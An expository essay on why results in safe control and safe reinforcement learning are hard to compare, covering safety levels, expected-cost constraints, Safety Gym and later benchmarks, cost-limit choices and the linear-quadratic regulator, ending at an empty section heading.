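# Rival Research Communities and Incomparable Benchmarks: Safe Control, Safe Reinforcement Learning and AI Safety

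## What two results must share to be comparable

Control theory is the branch of engineering that makes physical systems behave as their designers intend. Its applications include the autopilot that holds an aircraft level and the regulator that keeps a chemical reactor at the right temperature. A control engineer usually starts from a mathematical model of the system, designs a controller (the rule that turns sensor readings into commands), and then tries to prove a property of the two together, such as that the aircraft will return to level flight after a gust. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a computer finds such a rule by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts the rule to increase the total reward. RL researchers call the rule a policy, but it is the same kind of thing as a controller, since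 both map what a system observes to what it does.

Researchers in safe control and safe reinforcement learning (RL) have published a great deal over the years on making machines act safely. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, reported that the literature on safe RL had grown from tens of publications to over a thousand in just a few years. But the two groups' results are hard to compare. One paper might prove that a robot arm never leaves a safe region, provided that the equations of its motion are right. Another might report that a simulated robot collides less often, on average, after a million practice steps. Both can be correct and still give little help to a reader choosing between the methods. Research on the safety of advanced AI systems is also divided, for example between theorists and experimenters or between developers and outside reviewers, and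 its results may never build on one another if nobody can compare them.

### Two fields from one equation

The common ancestor is dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. Suppose a system is in state $s$. An action $a$ earns a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves the system to a new state $s'$, possibly with some randomness. Let $V^*(s)$ be the largest total reward that any policy can expect to collect from $s$ onwards, where each step of delay shrinks a reward by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. Then

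$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big] \Big].$$

The best decision now depends only on the immediate reward and the value of the next state. A computer can therefore start with a poor guess at $V^*$ and apply the equation repeatedly to reach the best policy. But computing the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ requires the probability of every possible next state for every action, and Powell, in *The communities of sequential decision problems*, judges that these probabilities can almost never be computed for real applications.

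Christopher Watkins dropped the assumption altogether when he developed Q-learning. In Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025*, he recalls coming home from a 1987 workshop with a paper by Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson, who had written a simple program that learned to balance a pole. He could not see why it worked. In his employer's library he found a 1962 textbook by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus that supplied the missing theory, but its methods assumed that the entire decision process was known. Watkins asked what a small animal inside one could learn if it knew nothing about the process's structure and encountered one state at a time. His answer, Q-learning, estimates how good each action is in each state and corrects the estimate after every step.

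Control engineers had given up part of the same assumption earlier. Adaptive control, which dates from the 1960s, deals with systems whose equations have a known form but contain some unknown or changing numbers, such as the friction in a joint. According to *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (2019), Bellman proposed enlarging the state to include a probability distribution over the unknown numbers. Engineers found it more practical to adjust the controller while the system ran. In one standard design, model-reference adaptive control, the engineer specifies an imaginary system that behaves well, and an update rule changes the controller's settings until the real system behaves the same way.

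The proof that this works usually uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity resembling energy that equals zero at the target, is positive everywhere else, and never rises as the system runs. There is no general method for constructing one. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, count thousands of papers over three decades in which adaptive-control researchers constructed such functions along with their controllers.

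Control and RL shared an equation but drifted apart, which Vernade and colleagues attribute to where each field did its work. RL developed within computer science, on simulators that allow millions of attempts and where a crash does no damage, while control engineers worked with physical plants. So control researchers came to expect a certificate, meaning a mathematical guarantee of stability or safety, while RL researchers came to expect a high score on a standard benchmark. Control engineers also tend to put stability ahead of optimality, because their literature contains many designs that are optimal in theory but fragile in practice. Barto and Sutton, by contrast, told Communications of the ACM in an interview that intelligence was about maximising and improving, unlike homeostasis, which keeps things the same.

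Training reinforces these habits. The teaching library *RLLBC-Lib* (2026) includes lessons on classical control partly because computer science students typically have little or no background in it. The two communities have not been completely separate, though. Powell dates their first mixing to the 1990s, when the engineering society IEEE began a series of joint workshops.

Vernade and colleagues illustrate both outlooks with the Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints. An RL researcher would ask it to run as far as possible in the time allowed, with no prescribed gait, while a control engineer would more naturally ask each joint to follow a given sequence of angles. The team trained an RL policy, which learned to run after about 200,000 steps, and then built a second version in which the policy chose target angles and a simple controller moved the joints towards them.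 In the original conditions the two versions performed about equally well, so a benchmark with fixed damping would have shown little difference between them. When the team halved the damping in all six joints, as lubrication might, the plain policy's performance dropped drastically. The two-layer version ran effectively again once an adaptive rule retuned its joint controller, but to achieve this the team altered the rule in ways that forfeit its theoretical guarantee.

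They conclude that many differences between the fields come from assumptions and priorities, and that the underlying problem is the same. If so, it should be possible to write the problem down once and state the assumptions explicitly.

### A common form for the problem

Brunke and colleagues did this for robots, using a formulation with three components. The system model, $x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k, u_k, w_k)$, gives the next state from the present state $x_k$, the command $u_k$ and a random disturbance $w_k$. The cost $J$ adds up how badly the robot does its task over a run of $N$ steps. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed. The constraints $c$ describe what the robot must avoid. For a drone in a room, $c$ could be the distance by which it has passed a safety line in front of the wall, so a negative number means it has not reached the line.

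Any of the three may be partly unknown, so each splits into a part that the designer has beforehand and a part that only data can supply. For the model,

$$f_k(x_k,u_k,w_k) = \bar f_k(x_k,u_k) + \hat f_k(x_k,u_k,w_k).$$

Here $\bar f$ might be the textbook equations of flight with an estimated weight, and $\hat f$ whatever those equations get wrong. Collect the known parts into prior knowledge $\mathcal{P} = \{\bar f, \bar c, \bar J\}$, and the recorded states, commands, constraint values and costs into a data set $\mathcal{D}$. Every method in either field is then a map

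$$(\mathcal{P}, \mathcal{D}) \mapsto \pi_k,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy. A traditional control method leans on $\mathcal{P}$. A typical RL method leaves $\bar f$ empty and leans on $\mathcal{D}$.

The word "safe" needs the same treatment, and Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels. At the strictest, Level III, the constraint is hard:

$$c_k^j(x_k,u_k,w_k) \le 0 \quad \text{for every step } k \text{ and every constraint } j.$$

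Level II is probabilistic. The constraint must hold with at least some chosen probability $p^j$ between 0 and 1:

$$\Pr\big(c_k^j(x_k,u_k,w_k) \le 0\big) \ge p^j.$$

At Level I the method only encourages safety. One way to do so is to permit a violation of size $\epsilon_j$, so that $c_k^j \le \epsilon_j$, and to add a penalty to the cost that grows with $\epsilon_j$. Another is to limit the average total over a run:

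$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c_k^j(x_k,u_k,w_k)\Big] \le d_j.$$

This last form, the expected-cost constraint, is the usual one in safe RL. It is at the lowest level because the average cost can stay within the limit even when some runs far exceed it.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a toy problem in which a machine can, at each step, go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, after which nothing more accrues. If every run must stay within a limit of 5 units of damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the average must stay within that limit, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Both policies average 5 units of reward and 5 of damage, so a table of averages would show them as identical. But under the second policy, about a third of runs end with more than 5 units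 of damage, and roughly one in six reaches 10 or more.

Even at the middle level, the probability can apply to each step or to the whole run. If failures are independent, a robot that satisfies its constraint with probability 99.9% at each step completes a 1,000-step run without a violation only about 37% of the time. A 99.9% guarantee for the whole run is therefore much stronger. Within the part of safe RL that works with explicit constraints, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found seven common formulations and little analysis of how they relate.

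Some of them do convert. Wachi and colleagues give an inequality that links the average number of unsafe steps to the chance of any unsafe step at all:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

The bound holds because every run with an unsafe step contains at least one, so the average number of unsafe steps per run is at least the probability that a run is unsafe. A policy that averages at most 0.01 unsafe steps per run is therefore completely safe in at least 99% of runs. The conversion is useless for a loose limit, because an average of 25 unsafe steps shows only that the probability is at most 25, which is true of any probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) likewise states that a suitably chosen expected-cost constraint can imply a limit on the chance of failure over a whole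 run, but that the two kinds of constraint are not equivalent.

### The terms of comparison

Two results about safe behaviour are comparable when they have the same prior knowledge, sample budget and success criterion. Prior knowledge, $\mathcal{P}$, is everything the designer supplies before the method receives data. The sample budget is the permitted size of $\mathcal{D}$, measured in seconds of operation or number of attempts. The success criterion is the rule for counting a result as good or safe, including the cost, the safety formula and its threshold.

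Published results rarely differ in only one of these factors. Brunke and colleagues found that methods which start from a model of the robot typically reach Level II or III, while RL methods without a model usually stop at Level I. A reader comparing a strong guarantee with a weak one can't tell how much of the gap comes from the method and how much from the richer $\mathcal{P}$. The amounts of data also differ widely. In demonstrations on safe-control-gym, the group's own set of simulated test tasks, a model-based method was tuned on 80 seconds of data, while the RL methods trained on more than nine hours. However, the two controlled different machines, and the group was not ranking them.

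Prior knowledge is the hardest of these to account for, because some of it doesn't look like knowledge. RL researchers often describe a method as "model-free" but frequently train it in a simulator, and somebody had to write the equations of motion into that simulator. Vernade and colleagues note that the simulator then acts as a model the method can query for data, even though most algorithms treat it as part of the outside world. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this traditional privilege "simulator omnipotence". A researcher who has the simulator can easily run a million steps, which a researcher with only the robot could not obtain.

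The following example, with made-up numbers, shows how much these choices matter. Two teams each build a controller to keep a drone hovering at a fixed point. Controller A is given the equations of flight and uses 10 seconds of flight data. Controller B has no model and uses 10,000 seconds of data, a little under three hours.

| What the comparison holds equal | Controller A | Controller B | Ahead |
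|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: each team's own published terms | 6 cm average error | 4 cm average error | B |
| 10 seconds of flight data each | 6 cm | 90 cm | A |
| 10,000 seconds of flight data each | 5 cm | 4 cm | B |
| Equations for both, 10 seconds of flight data each | 6 cm | 3 cm, after practice in a simulator built from the equations | B |
| Published terms, but success means never leaving a safe zone in 1,000 flights | 0 flights outside | 12 flights outside | A |

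Which row is fair depends on the reader's situation. A company with a single expensive drone and no simulator should use the second row, and one with a good simulator should use the fourth. A company that flies near people should probably use the last row and ignore the centimetres. Because the ranking of the two methods depends on the terms of the comparison, a paper that omits those terms leaves out part of its result.

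Shared test software helps only if it records the right things. Brunke and colleagues observed that earlier RL test suites such as Safety Gym could check constraints but lacked an interface that also supported control methods and gave them the available equations. A control engineer therefore has no proper way to test controller A on such a suite.

### Other reasons why results fail to line up

Incomparability is different from noise and irreproducibility. If controller B's error is 4 cm in one training run and 9 cm in the next, the result is noisy, and its team can get a stable average by doing more runs. A result is irreproducible if another laboratory follows the paper and can't get the same number, perhaps because the result depended on careful tuning that the paper left out. Brunke and colleagues found this to be a current problem in RL and noted that only a minority of the published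 research came with its software. Open code and a full account of the settings would fix much of it. Neither remedy fixes incomparability. If both drone teams released everything and flew many more trials, their numbers would be precise and reproducible but would still measure different things.

Philosophers of science have a stronger notion, incommensurability, which Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend made famous in 1962. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, the term means having no common measure and goes back to Euclid. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. Kuhn applied the term to theories on either side of a scientific revolution, whose supporters use the same words for different things. For example, Ptolemy counted the sun as a planet but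 not the earth, and Copernicus did the reverse. The sentence "planets orbit the sun" therefore makes no sense in Ptolemy's vocabulary, rather than simply being false.

Late in his career Kuhn extended the idea to neighbouring specialties of the same period, which he compared to species that have branched from a common ancestor. Control and RL resemble such specialties, except that their terms translate into each other. Reward is negative cost. The control engineer's equation with a disturbance added and the RL researcher's table of transition probabilities are two ways to write the same dynamics. Vernade and colleagues list the paired terms side by side, and the translation loses nothing essential. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does warn of persistent confusion between economists and RL researchers, who use terms such as "model" and "policy" with different meanings, but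 defining the terms in a paper's first paragraph would prevent much of that confusion.

Kuhn's argument about values fits better. He argued that scientists weigh values such as accuracy, simplicity and scope differently, and that no neutral procedure forces them all to choose the same theory. Commentators call this methodological incommensurability. An experiment can't settle whether a proof about a simplified robot is worth more than a high score on a complicated one, because the answer depends on what the robot is for. Still, Kuhn insisted that incommensurable theories can be compared. Similarly, people can agree on every number in the drone table while disagreeing over which row matters.

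### The claim under test

The suspicion that divided research communities hold back progress is easier to examine as a chain of four steps:

1. Communities that study the same problem report results on different terms.
2. Readers therefore cannot rank the methods.
3. Weaker methods survive, because nothing weeds them out, and researchers repeat work that another community has already done.
4. The best achievable result stops improving.

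Each step can hold while the next one fails, so each needs its own evidence.

For control and RL, there is little doubt about the first step but more about the second. In 2021, Brunke and colleagues listed fair comparison between algorithms with different assumptions as an open question. Yet *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) describes a large body of studies, beginning with work on a power system in 2009, that compare RL with model-based control in particular applications. The paper's narrower criticism is that these studies can only reach a conclusion after someone has tuned and trained an RL agent. It proposes a test that estimates, without training an agent, how much uncertainty about the model harms a controller's performance. RL and model-based control can therefore be ranked, but doing so takes considerable time and effort, and each result covers only one application.

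On the third step, researchers do duplicate each other's work. A central idea in modern RL theory is optimism in the face of uncertainty, in which a learner treats an option it has barely tried as if it were as good as the evidence allows, and so tries it. Vernade and colleagues report that researchers in control and in statistics discovered this idea independently, citing papers from 1982 and 1985. Powell describes a method for allocating resources over time that developed within operations research without anyone recognising its relation to Bellman's work. Neither case includes an estimate of the effort wasted, and neither shows a weaker method surviving because nobody could compare it with a better one. Independent discovery can waste years, but it can also reassure researchers that an idea is sound.

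The last step is the most serious and the hardest to establish, since progress may be slow simply because the problem is difficult. Some recent work also points the other way. Mestres and colleagues, who work in a mechanical engineering department, adapted a standard RL algorithm to accept either expected-cost or whole-run probability constraints, with a proven bound on how far the policy can break them during training. They ran the policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone with no further training on the hardware. Some of the proof's assumptions do not hold for the version that ran on the robots, so the bound is not proven for that version. Even so, the work is progress across the divide, made while the terms still differed. Evidence for the fourth step would have to be a best result, measured on fixed terms, that stays flat while the communities report separately and starts to rise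 once they report alike.

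## Safety Gym and the meaning of a safe policy

RL researchers had trouble comparing safety results even with one another. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei at OpenAI, observed that papers on safe RL used different environments (the simulated worlds in which a policy trains) and different evaluation procedures. Some teams plotted average cost during training and preferred the method whose curve had fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Others counted how many times a robot entered a forbidden state during training. A method could easily do well on the plot and badly on the count. Ray and colleagues proposed a standard way to state the problem and built Safety Gym, a suite of simulated tasks for testing methods on it.

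### Separating the task from the danger

Their standard is constrained RL. The designer writes a reward for doing the task and a separate cost for doing harm, then sets a limit $d$ on the cost. In the version Ray and colleagues used for their experiments, a policy should maximize its average total reward over an episode (one attempt of fixed length) while keeping its average total cost at or below $d$. This is the expected-cost constraint, which belongs to the weakest of Brunke and colleagues' three safety levels.

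The alternative is a single reward with a penalty subtracted for every unsafe act. Ray and colleagues objected that a designer can't know beforehand which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to plough through obstacles, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing at all. A limit is easier to state, and it reflects the fact that safety requirements can usually be met, after which further reductions in unsafe behavior make the system no safer in any useful sense.

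Somebody still has to write the cost function, and a mistake in it can produce an unsafe policy. Critics therefore suspected that constraints only move the difficulty of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues replied that methods for learning rewards from human judgements could also learn costs, and that a learned cost might transfer better between tasks, since a rule against striking people is the same whatever the robot is building. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) has since introduced such a method, which infers the cost from comparisons between pairs of robot trajectories. In its robot experiments, however, a program with access to the true costs made the comparisons instead of people.

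Safety Gym has 18 constrained environments, one for every combination of three robots, three tasks and two densities of obstacles. The Point robot turns and slides on a flat plane, the Car has two driven wheels, and the Doggo walks on four legs. Depending on the task, the robot must reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a target, while avoiding some mixture of hazards (circles on the floor), fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and wrong buttons. Another nine environments contain no dangers and are for debugging. The software rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so the robot can't rely on a memorised route.

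The cost is 1 for any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, so driving over a painted circle counts as much as hitting a moving object. Ray and colleagues left the limit $d$ out of the environments because they considered it the human designer's choice. In their experiments they set it at 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so a policy could be unsafe in 2.5% of steps on average and still pass.

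### Three numbers and a ranking rule

The evaluation protocol has three measurements. The final return is the average total reward per episode at the end of training. The final constraint violation is the amount by which the average cost per episode then exceeds the limit. The cost rate covers the whole of training:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{total cost over all of training}}{\text{total number of training steps}}.$$

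Ray and colleagues wanted this last number because they expected robots to start learning in the real world, where accidents during training can do real harm. They knew the choice was debatable, since one could instead add up only the costs above the limit, but they argued that equal amounts of cost typically mean equal amounts of risk, whether above or below the limit. Dividing by the number of steps makes runs of different lengths roughly comparable. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, $\rho_c \le 0.025$ means that the average cost per training episode was within the limit.

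The Safety Gym paper admits that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one, although the steady one is clearly preferable. It also notes that a much longer run can have a low cost rate despite a bad beginning. Suppose a robot takes 100,000 unsafe steps in its first million and none afterwards. Its cost rate is 0.1 if training stops at one million steps and 0.01 if training continues to ten million, but the number of unsafe steps is the same.

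They tested five algorithms. PPO and TRPO are standard RL algorithms that ignore the cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a penalty whose weight rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. CPO, which Achiam had introduced with other colleagues in 2017, uses a local approximation at each update to calculate how to stay within the limit. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps and the Doggo for 100 million, with three training runs per environment. The scores below are averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1 on each measure.

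| Algorithm | Final return | Final violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO earned more than three times the return of PPO-Lagrangian, but Ray and colleagues judged that it performed poorly by comparison. They did so because they count any policy that breaks the constraint as strictly worse than any policy that satisfies it, whatever their returns.

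The order changes under a different rule. Suppose a buyer would give up $w$ units of return on this scale to remove one unit of violation. CPO then scores $0.784 - 0.593w$ and PPO-Lagrangian scores $0.24 - 0.026w$, so CPO is ahead for any $w$ below about 0.96. For example, a buyer with $w = 0.9$ thinks PPO's violations are nine-tenths as bad as its return is good, and should still prefer CPO to PPO-Lagrangian.

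The rule also needs a tolerance. PPO-Lagrangian's violation of 0.026 is above zero, but Ray and colleagues count it as compliant because they accept averages "within noise of zero". Without that tolerance, both methods violate the limit and the rule can't rank them. The rule also doesn't require a compliant policy to be useful. On the six Doggo environments, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.0, so it stayed nearly within the limit by making almost no progress on the tasks.

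The result for CPO contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced it. One of that paper's authors also worked on the new comparison. Ray and colleagues attributed the contradiction to errors in CPO's approximation and inferred that the new environments were harder than those in earlier tests. They had also left out a component of the original method that predicts failures, and they warned that their hand-tuned settings did not show any algorithm at its best. With those reservations, moving the methods onto shared tasks overturned a published ranking.

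### Two policies with the same average

Two hypothetical policies both average 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, which is the limit. The steady policy has exactly 25 in every episode, while the erratic policy has none in 39 episodes and 1,000 in the fortieth.

| Over 40 episodes | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe steps per episode | 25 | 25 |
| Unsafe steps as a share of all steps | 0.025 | 0.025 |
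| Episodes with at most 25 unsafe steps | 40 | 39 |
| Episodes with no unsafe step | 0 | 39 |
| Satisfies a hard constraint | No | No |

The steady policy and the erratic policy both pass the standard test with identical scores. Someone who can tolerate a little harm but never a lot will choose the steady policy, while someone for whom any harm ruins the episode will choose the erratic one.

A control engineer would reject both policies, because a single unsafe step is a counterexample to the guarantee. A count of 25 unsafe steps may be meaningless on a physical machine. A Safety Gym robot can collect 1,000 unsafe steps in one episode because it can drive into a painted circle and carry on, but a drone that hits a wall may be unable to continue. The engineer would also want to know what was different about the fortieth episode. If the erratic policy fails whenever an obstacle approaches from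 behind, the engineer would need to design around that condition, which the average doesn't show.

An RL researcher may have good reasons to accept the average. If the cost represents wear on a joint or charge drawn from a battery, the total matters, not when each unit is incurred. A model-free method can also estimate an average from sampled episodes and improve it in small steps. The hard constraint is much more difficult to confirm by sampling, since 40 episodes without a violation are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a policy that fails in 7% of episodes. And if every available method breaks the hard constraint on a cluttered floor, a pass-or-fail test can't distinguish between them.

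The erratic policy is an extreme case of a common pattern. Li and colleagues point out that costs in safe RL tend to be heavy-tailed, with a few episodes far worse than the rest, because one accident leads to others. For example, a robot that has just hit an obstacle is likely to stay in a bad position for the next few steps.

Real scores show the same pattern. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) tested methods on Safety-Gymnasium, the extended version of Safety Gym that other researchers now maintain. On its harder Point Goal task, their own method averaged a cost of 18 per episode, within a limit of 25, and completed 68% of episodes without any violation. The other 32% must therefore have averaged a cost of about 56. On a swimming task, the two criteria ranked their method and a rival, CUP, in opposite orders. CUP had the lower average cost, 0.14 against 0.87, but completed fewer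 episodes without a violation, 90% against 98%. Results varied widely between training runs, so that gap may be noise.

### Who sets the limit

Ray and colleagues left the limit to the designer of the system, but a benchmark has no such designer, so in practice the person running the experiment chooses it. Li and colleagues set it at 5 for three walking and running tasks, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. They describe scaling the limit with difficulty as standard protocol. They argue that a single limit would be so loose on easy tasks that it excluded nothing and so tight on hard ones that no method could complete them.

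Li and colleagues tested the argument by applying a limit of 20 to every task, which made the tasks nearly unworkable. The return of PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the true costs, fell from 4.77 to 1.81 on Push and from 8.96 to 2.62 on Button. The returns of the other methods dropped as well, and they concluded that the uniform limit made the methods indistinguishable. That is true of the returns of the leading three, but their costs still showed which policy broke the limit. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within it on both tasks, while a method that learned its costs with a standard preference model exceeded it, with costs of about 28 on Push and 26 on Button.

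*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) uses a single cost limit and has the opposite problem. This newer suite has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, and it runs far faster than Safety-Gymnasium because it uses graphics processors. The limit is always 25 per episode, although episodes last from 200 to 2,000 steps, so it allows one unit of cost every 8 steps in the shortest task and every 80 steps in the longest ones. On the easiest level of two tasks, PPO finished within the limit while ignoring the cost completely, so the limit had no effect. On another task, PPO's cost was 1,153.

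Li and colleagues are therefore right that one number can't suit every task, but their limit of 40 on Button reflects how hard the task is for current methods, not how bad it would be to hit something. Wagner and colleagues object that using positive limits like this confuses the statement of the problem with a setting of the algorithm. A limit chosen so that today's methods can earn a decent return would be the wrong starting point for a company that wanted to know whether a robot was safe enough to share a room with people.

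A sharp limit also gives different labels to methods with nearly equal costs. On the easiest level of CRAX's Point Goal task, the method FOCOPS had a return of 37.2 and a cost of 25.1, and Tomilin and colleagues counted it as unsafe. PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9, so it counted as safe and was ranked the best method on that task. In a shorter experiment with fewer training runs, FOCOPS had a cost of 24.8 with the same settings.

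Publishing results at several limits would help. Tomilin and colleagues reported results for PPO-Lagrangian at limits of 15, 25 and 35, and found that tightening the limit reduced return much more than loosening it by the same amount increased it. Readers can use such results to look up the return at the limit that matches their tolerance for harm, which they can't do with a single score at 25.

### Training towards zero violations

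The standard expected-cost constraint becomes a hard constraint when $d = 0$, the setting Wagner and colleagues used. Costs are never negative, so their expected value can be zero only if violations have probability zero.

Training a policy to meet it is difficult. When the policy exceeds the limit, CPO uses each update solely to reduce cost, and with a limit of zero it may do this for most of training. The policy learns to avoid danger by avoiding the goal as well. Wagner and colleagues propose SB-TRPO, which calculates the largest reduction in cost that a small update could achieve, requires only a fixed fraction of it (three-quarters in their main experiments), and uses the remaining freedom to increase the reward. They prove that, when the problem has finitely many states and actions, an idealised version converges to the lowest achievable cost and the best return available at that cost.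 The proof does not cover the version they ran, which estimates its updates from samples.

To assess safety as a hard constraint, Wagner and colleagues measured the share of episodes with no violation and a "safe reward" that counts any episode containing a violation as zero. SB-TRPO completed 99% of episodes without a violation on one circling task and 100% on a hopping task, but only 66% to 79% on the harder navigation tasks. Several older methods had a higher share of violation-free episodes on some of these. C-TRPO reached 88% on Point Goal, but its return was negative because it tended to move away from the goal. No method came close to 100% on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding separate safeguards before deployment. A control engineer would recognise the aim of this work but would not consider it met when only 68% of episodes are free of violations.

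The team also raised the limit for four older methods from 0 to 15. This brought no benefit on the swimming task, where CPO's clean episodes fell from 99% to almost none and its safe reward stayed around zero. Wagner and colleagues say much the same of the circling task, but their results there show some benefit from the looser limit. CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3, while its clean episodes fell from 99% to 54%. Some users might accept that trade-off, though presumably not for a robot that works beside people.

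### Harm during training

Ray and colleagues treat harm during training as equal in importance to the quality of the finished policy. Later work does so less consistently. Wagner and colleagues leave harm during training out of scope and assume that training happens in a simulator or another controlled setting. This is reasonable if the simulator is good, but it removes the problem that Ray and colleagues introduced the cost rate to address.

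Tomilin and colleagues do measure violations during training, but with a different formula. They take the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, average it over training, and divide by the limit. Costs below the limit don't count, and Ray and colleagues had argued against this kind of measure. But it fixes a weakness they admitted in their own measure, the cost rate, which can be the same for a run that never exceeds the limit and one that often does. Suppose the limit is 25, one run has a cost of 24 in every episode, and another alternates between 0 and 48. Their cost rates are equal, but on the newer measure the steady run scores 0 and the alternating run scores 0.46. Both measures are reasonable, but a score on one can't be converted into a score on the other.

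The training record can change a reader's view of a method. In the CRAX tests, P3O, another constrained algorithm, had the highest return among compliant methods more often than any other method. A closer comparison looked at four methods on the easiest level. Of the tasks where at least one of the four broke the cost limit during training, P3O exceeded it the most on all but one. On one of these tasks, which required a simulated humanoid to stay below a set speed, P3O's average overshoot was more than the entire permitted cost, although its finished policy was within the cost limit. Overshoots during training can be ignored in simulation, but probably not on an expensive robot.

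### Whether the standard worked within RL

Safety Gym gave RL researchers a common vocabulary and a family of tasks that later suites still draw on. At least one of its findings has lasted. In 2019, PPO-Lagrangian mostly stayed within the limit but gave up a great deal of return to do so. Seven years later, Tomilin and colleagues tested it on harder tasks and found that it satisfied the limit in 96% of their 24 settings but had the best return among compliant methods in only two.

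The findings about CPO have held up less well. On the six Point environments in 2019, CPO matched unconstrained PPO's return but exceeded the cost limit, while PPO-Lagrangian got about a third of that return and nearly met the limit. In later tests by Wagner and colleagues on Point Goal, CPO had an average cost of 9.3 and a negative return, while PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 42 and a positive return. The later tests also lowered the limit from 25 to 0, doubled the amount of training and used different code. The published scores don't show how much each change contributed to the reversal.

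Comparisons are also sensitive to tuning. On CRAX's box-pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues changed one ordinary PPO setting, unrelated to safety, that limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO-Lagrangian's return rose from 25 to 81 with its cost still just under the limit, and it overtook FOCOPS, which scored about 50. Researchers who kept the default would have reported the opposite ranking in good faith.

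Many published rankings may also be based on too few training runs. The typical margin of error on a CRAX score was about 40% of the score with three runs, the number that Ray and colleagues used per environment, and 22% with five. The 2019 averages cover 18 environments, so they should be steadier, and the gap in return between CPO and PPO-Lagrangian is probably too large to be due to chance. Smaller gaps on single tasks are less reliable.

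Scores on the new suites are also hard to compare with older results. Tomilin and colleagues made most of the tasks they inherited harder, and they say that scores on these can't be compared with published Safety-Gymnasium results. They closely matched one task, in which a four-legged robot must stay below a speed limit. On that task, PPO-Lagrangian reached a return of about 3,000 in both suites, with its cost staying around 25, so results can carry over when researchers match the conditions.

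The standard has therefore made results comparable within a paper when its authors run every method themselves, at the same limit and with similar care over tuning. It has done much less to make results comparable between papers, because it fixed the form of the success criterion but not the limit or the sample budget. Training budgets in the experiments described here range from 2 million to 500 million steps.

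Prior knowledge has varied much less, since nearly all the methods in these tests learn without a model of the robot. Ray and colleagues argued that a method with no model and no record of past experience must keep having accidents to learn about them, and they thought that methods with a model or a memory might do better. CRAX provides no evidence on models, because Tomilin and colleagues left model-based methods for future work.

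## What a model is worth in data

Control engineers usually have a model of the machine, which takes working hours rather than data to build. To measure how much data the model replaces, researchers need a task that can be attempted both by methods that are given a model and by methods that learn from data, preferably one where they can calculate the best possible score.

### A problem with a known best answer

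The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is a standard problem in control theory, in which a controller must hold a system near a target without spending too much effort. The system follows a linear equation:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t.$$

Here $x_t$ lists the deviations from the target, such as errors in position and speed, $u_t$ is the command, and $w_t$ is a random disturbance. The matrix $A$ describes how deviations develop on their own, and $B$ describes how commands change them. The controller should minimise the long-run average of

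$$x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t,$$

where $Q$ sets the price of deviation and $R$ the price of effort.

An engineer who knows $A$ and $B$ can calculate the best controller exactly. It is a fixed matrix $K$ that turns deviations into commands, $u_t = -Kx_t$, with

$$K = (R + B^\top M B)^{-1} B^\top M A,$$

$$M = Q + A^\top M A - A^\top M B\,(R + B^\top M B)^{-1} B^\top M A.$$

The equation for $M$ is a Riccati equation, which standard software solves easily. In the simplest case, where $x$ and $u$ are single numbers and $A = B = Q = R = 1$, it reduces to $M^2 = M + 1$, so $M$ is about 1.618 and $K$ about 0.618. The best controller cancels roughly 62% of the deviation at every step. No controller can bring the average cost below 1.618 times the variance of the disturbance, so anyone who tests a learning method on this problem can measure how far its average cost exceeds that minimum.

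Benjamin Recht, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, argued for LQR as a meeting point for the two fields in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018). He argued that many machines are close to linear over their operating range, partly because engineers work hard to make them so. He also thought that a complicated method that fails on a simple problem probably has a flaw.

LQR becomes a learning problem when $A$ and $B$ are unknown. The obvious approach is nominal control, which is to apply random commands, fit the two matrices to the recorded responses, and solve the Riccati equation as if the fit were perfect. A model-free method skips the fit and either adjusts $K$ directly or learns to predict future cost and chooses commands from the predictions.

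### Random search on the standard tasks

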